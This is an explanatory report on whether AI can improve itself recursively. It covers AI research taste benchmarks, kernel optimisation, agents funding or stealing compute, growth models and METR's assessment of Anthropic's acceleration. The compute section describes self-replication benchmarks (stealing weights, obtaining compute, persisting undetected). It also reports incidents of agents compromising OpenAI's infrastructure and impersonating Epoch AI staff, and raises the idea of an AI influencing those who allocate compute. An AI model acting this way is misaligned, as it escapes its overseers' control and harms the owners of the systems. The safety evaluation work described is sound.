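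The agents could also ask an AI reviewer for comments. The reviewer never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and didn't recognize that the criticism called for a different experiment.

The team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset, but it again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

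The study used only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, as they acknowledge. Still, the detailed logs and the AI reviewer's verdicts make simple bias an unlikely explanation for the low scores. It is less clear how much of the work on a leading model involves questions like these, and stronger models have come out since the study.

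### What people still do

These experiments differ in how much they leave to the AI.

| Experiment | What the AI could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffolding | The model, the tests and the search procedure |
| Autoresearch | A small model's training script | The measure of quality and the five-minute limit |
| *PostTrainBench* | Training data and method | The base model, the target test and the budget |
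| Ten behavioural faults | Training data and method | The faults, the tests and the rules against cheating |
| Sonnet 5 training Opus 4.8 | Training data | The method, the audit and the earlier training |
| NeurIPS questions | How to answer the question and what counted as evidence | The question, the budget and the form of the result |

People chose the problem in every case, and they chose how to measure success in all but the last. People at Anthropic still choose both the problem and the measure of success.

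### Whether research taste is improving

Research taste covers several abilities, and AI is not improving at all of them equally.

It is improving fastest at designing experiments for a given problem. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separated this skill from programming by having one AI plan the experiments and another carry them out. There were eight tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model, and each allowed 40 hours on one chip. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the better attempt set the standard. The main measure is

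compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed ÷ chip-hours the AI needed to reach the same score

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from about 1.2 to 4.4. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Models are reaching the experts' level much sooner, but their lead at the end of the 40 hours is growing more slowly. Their final progress relative to the expert's has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

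They also depend on having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rules on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts Claude was compared with had seen the rules. But the drop fits what happened with the NeurIPS questions, as does the finding that models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation.

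Evidence on choosing the next step is more mixed. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

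Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher could have done better. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At rates of 64% and 20%, a model would win more than half of all comparisons only if the researcher could have done better in over two-thirds of decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% still suggests progress, since Anthropic tested all the models on the same cases.

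Models show little sign of progress at judging research proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to score proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score the proposals again. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. Other researchers would agree with the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

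Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. The scores are too imprecise to rank the models, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points each, but they show no sign of rapid improvement.

A model can agree with experts and still be wrong, because experts can misjudge ideas that haven't been tested. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel than human researchers' ideas. That advantage disappeared once experts had carried out both sets of ideas. A model that disagrees with the researchers in TASTE might therefore sometimes be correct, though nobody has shown this.

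Choosing the research question is the hardest part to measure. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same broad tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Reviewers who didn't know which work was AI-written gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, so these were probably weak ideas rather than opportunities researchers had missed.

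In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers gave the papers low marks for novelty and generality. The one or two sentences that set the agent's field also affected the kind of research it did, so people still had a large influence on the direction.

### Whether incremental progress is enough

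Anthropic replies that AI research may not need much taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from the routine work Clark described, enlarging and repairing systems, which Claude does well.

Much of the evidence supports this. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' solutions by originality and found none with a truly new component. The experts' solutions had none either, and most of them combined known methods. Novelty didn't reliably help with the behavioural faults. When Chen and colleagues required agents to propose more original methods, the best agent did much better in audits of power-seeking but worse in audits of excessive agreement with users.

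But incremental work isn't always easy to score. Answering the NeurIPS questions took no breakthrough like the Transformer, but it did take a suitable dataset, a large enough experiment and the sense to start again when an approach failed. In the weak-supervision project, the agents nearly reached the ceiling on small models, but their method transferred poorly to large ones. Finding out what breaks at full size is part of routine research, and small experiments don't test it.

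Anthropic also argues that AI would keep speeding up research even if it never developed good taste, because people could spend their time setting directions. This is true, but the time people need for that would limit the speed-up. Suppose setting directions is 5% of the work and AI does the other 95% ten times as fast. The whole job then takes 14.5% as long, so it goes about seven times as fast. Even if the AI's share took no time, the job could go at most 20 times as fast, though that would still transform the field.

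Faster incremental work would also run out of improvements sooner. If a major new idea is needed every five years at today's pace, one will be needed every six months at ten times that pace. Unless AI learns to produce those ideas, progress will slow until people do.

A large developer could test this on its next model by running two research programmes with the same starting model and the same compute. In one, people would choose the questions and decide which results to trust, while AI did everything else. In the other, AI would make those decisions too, with no instruction except to build a better successor. Outsiders would compare the two successors on new tests. The AI-run programme would have to match the other for at least two generations, because in the first generation it would still be relying on a model whose development people had directed.

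## Whether an AI can obtain its own computing power

AI systems already help their developers get more work out of existing chips, and revenue from these systems pays for new chips. Nobody has publicly shown an AI that obtained, by itself, anything close to the compute needed to train a leading model. An AI acting alone could try to use its chips more efficiently, earn money to rent more, or use other people's chips without permission.

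### Getting more from the same chips

Making a program twice as fast gets as much extra work done as doubling the number of chips it runs on. Much of a neural network's running time goes to kernels, which are small programs for basic operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers. An agent can rewrite a kernel and then test it quickly and fairly reliably by timing it and checking that its answers are still right.

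Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones go into a database that supplies examples for the next round. The agent made one kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's compute worldwide, and it removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip.

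The two training figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. The process is recursive because Gemini models made training Gemini models faster, but halving the training time would take 69 successive reductions of 1%.

By May 2026, Google was regularly using the agent in chip design, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, the agent also matched months of human work on the rules for which data to keep in fast memory. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, though Google's own training code probably had much less waste left to remove.

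Results from Meta suggest the same thing. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that an agent's kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The agent's kernels were only competitive with those that experts had written by hand, but the agent wrote them in hours rather than weeks.

The search for better kernels also uses compute. In *FastKernels* (2026), a benchmark based on kernels in commercial use, a typical long-running agent needed about 2,000 hours of agent time to work through the set, while OpenAI's Codex did about as well in 321 hours. A large company quickly recovers the compute it uses on this search, because a 1% saving across 700,000 chips frees 7,000 of them. An agent with 500 chips would recover it more slowly, since the same percentage saving would free only five.

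AI can also make more kinds of chip usable. Willison transcribed a November 2026 video for investors in which Anthropic said its Mythos model had got Claude running on AMD chips in three days, with almost no human help. Moving to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. Anthropic also expects Claude to find ways to make algorithms more efficient by itself, but the company was selling shares at the time, so this forecast deserves more caution than the AMD result.

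### Company budgets and revenue

An AI inside a large developer gets its compute from the company's budget. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents across the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this spending has recently been doubling roughly every month.

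The agents don't control these budgets. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system. In August they restricted work on the company's Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to AI research using other models.

Customers and investors pay for AI companies' computing power. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion a few months later, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for chips to train the next models. This economic loop is already running, with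 people signing the contracts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback in its growth model.

### An agent that pays its own way

The software-repairing agent would have to do this without a company behind it, and it could buy compute for training only with what was left after its running costs, which can be high. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent program OpenClaw, ran up a bill of $1.3 million in a month for 100 coding agents, or about $13,000 per agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. Cheaper settings would reduce that to about $3,000 per agent.

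Suppose each copy of the agent costs $3,000 a month to run and earns $4,000 from repairs. A thousand copies would then produce a surplus of $1 million a month. They would need enough customers to keep them all busy, while competing with anyone who could rent an equally good model. Competition would tend to push the price of a repair down towards the cost of running the agent. To keep earning a surplus, the agent would need something its competitors lacked, such as a better model or a trusted name.

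Today's agents would struggle to run such a business reliably. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent could still earn money, because customers will accept less reliable work if it is cheap enough. But running a business also means finding customers, setting prices and settling disputes for months, and a test of separate tasks doesn't measure whether an agent can do this.

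Access to financial tools seems to be a smaller obstacle, since an agent that could earn a surplus would probably find a way to spend it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI agents to financial services. Earlier interfaces mostly let agents read and analyse data, but between December 2024 and July 2025 a growing share of new ones let them make transfers and trades.

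### Taking compute without permission

An AI could also try to copy itself onto computers without their owners' permission. The institute uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test the skills this would take. The tasks cover obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining compute, copying the model onto it and keeping the model running. Some of these skills, such as buying compute from a cloud provider, would be just as useful to an agent acting legally.

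On 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and compute, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

In a real attempt, an agent would have to complete every stage. With an independent 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. It would also have to avoid detection throughout. The institute judged the models of 2025 unlikely to succeed in real conditions and found no evidence that any had spontaneously tried to replicate. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate, because the tasks are simplified. The results are more than a year old, though, and newer models are much better at long tasks, so the scores have probably risen.

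Agents have broken through security boundaries outside such tests. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service used for training. In October, agents taking part in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, though Epoch AI found that they had not accessed private data. Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI reported that agents had used stolen compute to run copies of themselves or train a successor.

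An AI that stole computing power would more plausibly use it to run copies of itself than to train a large successor. A copy needs only a few chips, and copies on different machines can work independently. Training a large successor takes many thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, and their owner would probably notice they were in use.

### What $1 million a month buys

The agent with 1,000 profitable copies can now go shopping for a training run. Epoch AI puts the largest one known, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, but training gets much less out of it. Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The run then needs

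5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 347 million chip-hours

At $2 a chip-hour, a training run of 347 million chip-hours costs $694 million. A budget of $1 million a month would cover about 685 chips, which would take 58 years to finish the run.

The real price is higher, at $2.82 an hour in November 2026 according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. That is close to the $2.74 for actual transactions in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices are higher still, with a median of $3.92 in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Epoch finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs may also be far bigger now.

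| Assumptions | H100s that $1 million a month rents | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|
| $2 an hour, 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 685 | 58 years |
| $2.82 an hour, same run | 486 | 82 years |
| $3.92 an hour, same run | 349 | 113 years |
| $2.82 an hour, run five times as large | 486 | 408 years |
| $2.82 an hour, original run, training methods three times as efficient | 486 | 27 years |
| $2.82 an hour, original run, training methods six times as efficient | 486 | 14 years |

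Renting stronger chips at advertised prices provides hardly any more computing power per dollar. Nvidia's newer B200 does a little over twice as many operations a second as an H100, but its median price, $7.99 according to Sarı, is also about twice as high.

Better training methods make much more difference. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year. Even at their conservative threefold rate, with rental prices unchanged, the agent would do better to save its money than to start training now. After three years the run would cost about $36 million, roughly what the agent would have saved. The agent would still have to discover the improved methods itself or get them from published work. To finish in a month, it would also have to find about 17,600 H100s to rent at once.

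Genewein and colleagues also estimate that, over the long run, hardware improvements let a dollar buy about 1.5 times as much compute each year. If the agent benefited from that too, its savings would cover the run in a little over two years. But it can't count on falling prices. SemiAnalysis recorded almost the same H100 price in July 2025 as in November 2026, and from February to April 2026 there were no H100s left to rent on demand. Even if the plan worked, the agent would have a model about as capable as one a leading developer had trained two or three years earlier.

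Instead of training from scratch, the agent could continue training a copy of its own parameters, if it had them, or start from a model that anyone can download. In October 2026, the best downloadable model was six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tests. With 486 chips, the agent could run about 35,000 ten-hour, single-chip jobs a month, each the size of a task in *PostTrainBench*. So $1 million a month is plenty for improving scaffolding and for a great deal of post-training, but the agent would still depend on a model that somebody else had produced in a large training run.

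### The gap between a laboratory and a lone agent

An AI inside a well-funded laboratory can avoid this problem. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is in New Carlisle. Amazon owns it and Anthropic uses it. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. On the assumptions above, the site could finish the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in three weeks. Renting that many H100s at $2.82 an hour each would cost about $1.4 billion a month.

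The supply of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from sixfold growth in 2023. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A lone agent would benefit if the growing supply made chips cheaper, but most of the new capacity goes to a few buyers. Five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they could refuse to rent to the agent or outbid it for chips.

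An AI that acquires its own compute outside a laboratory is the clearest case of recursive self-improvement as a closed loop, but it would have far too few chips to keep up with the leading models. An AI inside a laboratory has the chips, but the loop isn't closed as long as people approve its budget. A company could close it by giving the AI authority over its own compute spending. Because compute is useful for almost any goal, an AI might also try to get more by influencing the people who allocate it, rather than by earning or stealing it.

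For an agent working alone, the deciding evidence would be growth in the amount of compute it buys with its own earnings. Researchers could give an agent a fixed starting sum, with no further investment or human help, and let it trade legally while paying market prices for everything, including its own running costs. Each quarter they would record how much compute its profits bought and whether its latest successor earned more per dollar of compute than the one before.

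Even if it made a profit, an agent that spends $12 million a year on compute would need to increase its budget about fivefold every year for five years to reach the $40 billion a year that Anthropic spends now. Anthropic's own spending has been growing about fourfold a year, with investors' help. If the agent and several successors kept increasing their budget faster than that, an AI could plausibly catch up without a laboratory. If growth stopped because the agent ran out of profitable work, the self-improvement loop would still depend on people to pay for its largest training runs.

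## Whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier

AI development has sped up, and AI itself is probably the main cause. Nobody has shown that progress would keep accelerating without more chips and people. That would happen only if AI's contribution to research grew faster than the remaining research got harder.

### A simple growth model

Algorithmic efficiency (A) doubles when a given result takes half as much training compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A for that task rose 700-fold.

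Suppose an AI company stops buying chips and has AI do all its research. If better methods reduce the computing power needed to run models as well as to train them, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to A.

The speed of progress depends on two numbers. The return to effort, λ, measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ, so λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The other number, β, measures how much harder ideas become to find. With effort fixed, each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(−β). Leaving out a constant that sets the time scale, this gives

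dA/dt = A × A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

where dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.

If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, each doubling of A doubles the research effort but cuts what a unit of effort achieves to 57% of its earlier level. Since 2 × 0.57 is about 1.15, the growth rate rises by 15% and the next doubling takes 13% less time. If β is instead 1.25, a unit of effort achieves 42% as much as before the doubling, so the growth rate falls and the next doubling takes 19% longer.

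The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |
| All doublings | 7.7 years | No end | No end |

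With β at 0.8, growth is hyperbolic, and infinitely many doublings of A take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. No real system could follow the model that far, but a thousandfold gain takes only ten doublings. With β at 1.25, A still grows without limit, but a thousandfold gain takes more than four times as long as with β at 0.8. Present estimates of algorithmic progress are too rough to tell these two values of β apart.

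### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The simple model assumes that research effort rises in proportion to A, but Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

In their model, a rise in algorithmic efficiency affects further progress in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI more capable, which adds to research effort. With chips and human labour fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

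direct elasticity of progress to A + (elasticity of progress to AI capability × elasticity of AI capability to A) > 1

Progress here means dA/dt. In the simple model, the direct elasticity is 1 − β and the product in brackets is λ, so the condition becomes λ > β. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken more and more research effort and the direct elasticity is well below 1, so the loop through AI capability would have to make up the difference.

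To test whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier, the team measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. By their figures, doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which implies that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore roughly double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

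When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI multiplies their output by four. If output rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose about 9% per point, roughly 60% of what the condition requires. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

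The 9% is probably too high as an average, because it relies on what staff said about their own output and human labour is only one part of research. But it could be too low for recent progress. If the gain from twofold to fourfold came during the last four points, the recent figure would be over 17%.

The 15% threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that estimate in the same formula, with growth in research effort unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, and at that level the loop would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

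Another weak point is the assumption that better methods and more compute have the same effect on capability. The paper cites research in which methods improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements help only in ever larger runs, progress would slow once compute stopped growing.

In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The calculation is a good guide to what companies should measure, but its inputs are too uncertain to show which side of the threshold the companies are on.

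### Why a strong loop can weaken

Work that AI can't speed up, such as people setting research directions, limits how much faster the whole project can go. If AI does 90% of a project 20 times as fast and the other 10% takes as long as before, the project runs only 6.9 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and the same arithmetic underlies Jones's "weak links" and part of Lambert's "lossy self-improvement".

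For compounding, the important question is how much the next improvement in AI would add.

| Speed of the AI's 90% | Speed of the whole project | Effect of making the AI's part another 1% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speed-up) | 1 | 0.90% |
| 20 | 6.9 | 0.31% |
| 200 | 9.6 | 0.04% |

The last column is an elasticity that forms part of the loop in the condition above. A loop can therefore be strong enough to accelerate today but too weak a few rounds later, even though the AI keeps getting better. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". A spurt can also end because one kind of improvement runs out. For example, if a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

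Anthropic has run into a bottleneck of this kind. As Claude produced more code, people couldn't review it fast enough, and staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. The company has since added an automated reviewer, which, in a test on old code changes, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. So the slow 10% can shrink, but progress can keep accelerating only if AI removes new bottlenecks about as quickly as they appear.

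### Whether better researchers can replace experiments

The most disputed bottleneck is the compute that researchers use to test ideas. According to one estimate in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. If AI multiplies research labour but not chips, the effect on progress depends on how well labour can substitute for compute.

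Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, adding labour always helps, but the gains are less than proportional. A more pessimistic formula is 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute), which makes the scarcer input much more important. The most pessimistic assumption is that each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute to contribute anything. In the table, labour and compute both start at 1, and only labour increases.

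| Research labour | Progress, Tadepalli's formula | Progress, pessimistic formula | Progress, fixed amount of compute per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 2.0 | 1 |

Under the pessimistic formula, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could only double the speed. Erdil and Barnett calculate that the process stops before efficiency has risen tenfold, and this result also depends on labour being a poor substitute for compute.

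People who expect runaway improvement reply that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose more informative tests, try ideas on small models first and abandon failures sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn's results support this, since the best model matched the experts' scores with less than half the chip-hours. But those tasks ran on a single chip. If an idea works only in a large model, testing it requires training a large model, however skilled the researcher is.

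Existing data don't settle whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer the answer from changes in the relative price of labour and compute, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get and compare the results. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

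### Delays and money

The simple model has no waiting time. Suppose that, with β at 0.8, every doubling also needs two months of training and testing that nobody can shorten. A then no longer reaches infinity by a fixed date, but its growth can still approach six doublings, or 64-fold, a year. If each doubling needed at least a year, A could at most double annually.

The number of chips doesn't stay fixed in practice either, because AI companies spend their revenue on more of them. In the fuller model by Cunningham and colleagues, economic loops of this kind add to the software loop, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the total exceeds 1. On their rough calibration, the software loop contributes about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to contribute more than about 0.4. Nobody knows whether they do, because there is little evidence on how much extra revenue a given gain in capability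 brings in.

Economic loops are slower because companies have to build data centres and chip factories, and they may run short of power or capital. Investors can shorten the wait by paying before the revenue arrives.

### Productivity at Anthropic

Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The company's leaders put it at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Lines merged per engineer per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 they were eight times the 2024 level.

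The eightfold figure overstates the gain in research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still calculates from it that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, provided each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as making all its technical employees work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The essay describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

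Part of the confusion comes from treating speed as value. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. AI makes it easy to do work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened without AI, so it was presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

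Controlled trials would be more reliable than surveys, but they have become hard to run. An earlier METR trial found that experienced programmers took 20% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next trial gave an unreliable answer because many developers refused to take part, not wanting to do any tasks without AI. The developers who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would have underestimated the benefit.

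### METR's assessment

Another way to judge AI's effect on research is to measure whether the resulting models are improving faster. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

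This access was unusually good, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

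The main evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Including models that Anthropic hasn't released affects this figure. Mowshowitz notes that the company's previous estimate was about 1.7.

| Estimate of the speed-up | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models |
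| 1.1 to 2.9 | Results from other ways of analysing the scores |
| 1.4 | The analysis with models from all developers included |
| About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising | METR's overall judgement about well-specified tasks |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate its progress at the time, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies, which would make the wider comparison misleading. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, so the benchmarks are becoming less useful for measuring further progress.

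Anthropic's view was similar in private but sounded more cautious in public. In August it had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that one indicator implied 1.97 by METR's calculation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

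METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably played a part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

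Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it might help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers would need both, among other things, to apply the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

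One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. None of this is evidence that the 1.9 figure is wrong, but accepting the 80% figure depends almost entirely on trusting METR's judgement.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

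If METR is right, AI must be increasing research labour far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capability depends on both training compute and better methods. Growth in training compute didn't speed up, so the methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter about equally in finding those methods, labour must have increased by the square of that, or four to nine times.

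That is well above what most of the surveys suggest, but Cotra says Anthropic's staff now informally report about a 12-fold gain from the newest internal models. A gain of that size across the 16 points used in the calibration would just meet the threshold. However, the newest models are presumably more than 16 points ahead, so the gain per point would be smaller.

Tadepalli thinks more chips explain part of the speed-up. Once AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If labour and research compute rose by the same factor, his exponents imply that labour would account for 55% of the gain, and METR's 80% would fall to about 44%. He argues from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders don't have the figures to confirm that research compute rose this way. If it did, the speed-up came partly from this economic feedback, and a company with a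 fixed stock of chips wouldn't have achieved the same speed-up.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) counts the doubled pace as evidence against the strictest view of compute bottlenecks, that extra labour achieves little unless compute also grows faster. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later and that the evidence for a runaway "could go either way". If Tadepalli is right that research compute also grew faster, the case against strict bottlenecks is weaker than Davidson believes.

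### Why a faster pace is not yet compounding

A single change can move AI progress from one steady pace to a faster one. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread begun in 2024, argues that this happened at OpenAI in 2024, when progress roughly doubled in speed around the time the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the speed-up. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 looks similar, so it may be a delayed effect of the same training method. On this account, each company sped up once, and the pace of the leading models has doubled only once.

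dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that another pattern also fits quite well. It has a one-time jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. That still leaves a real acceleration, but a smaller one.

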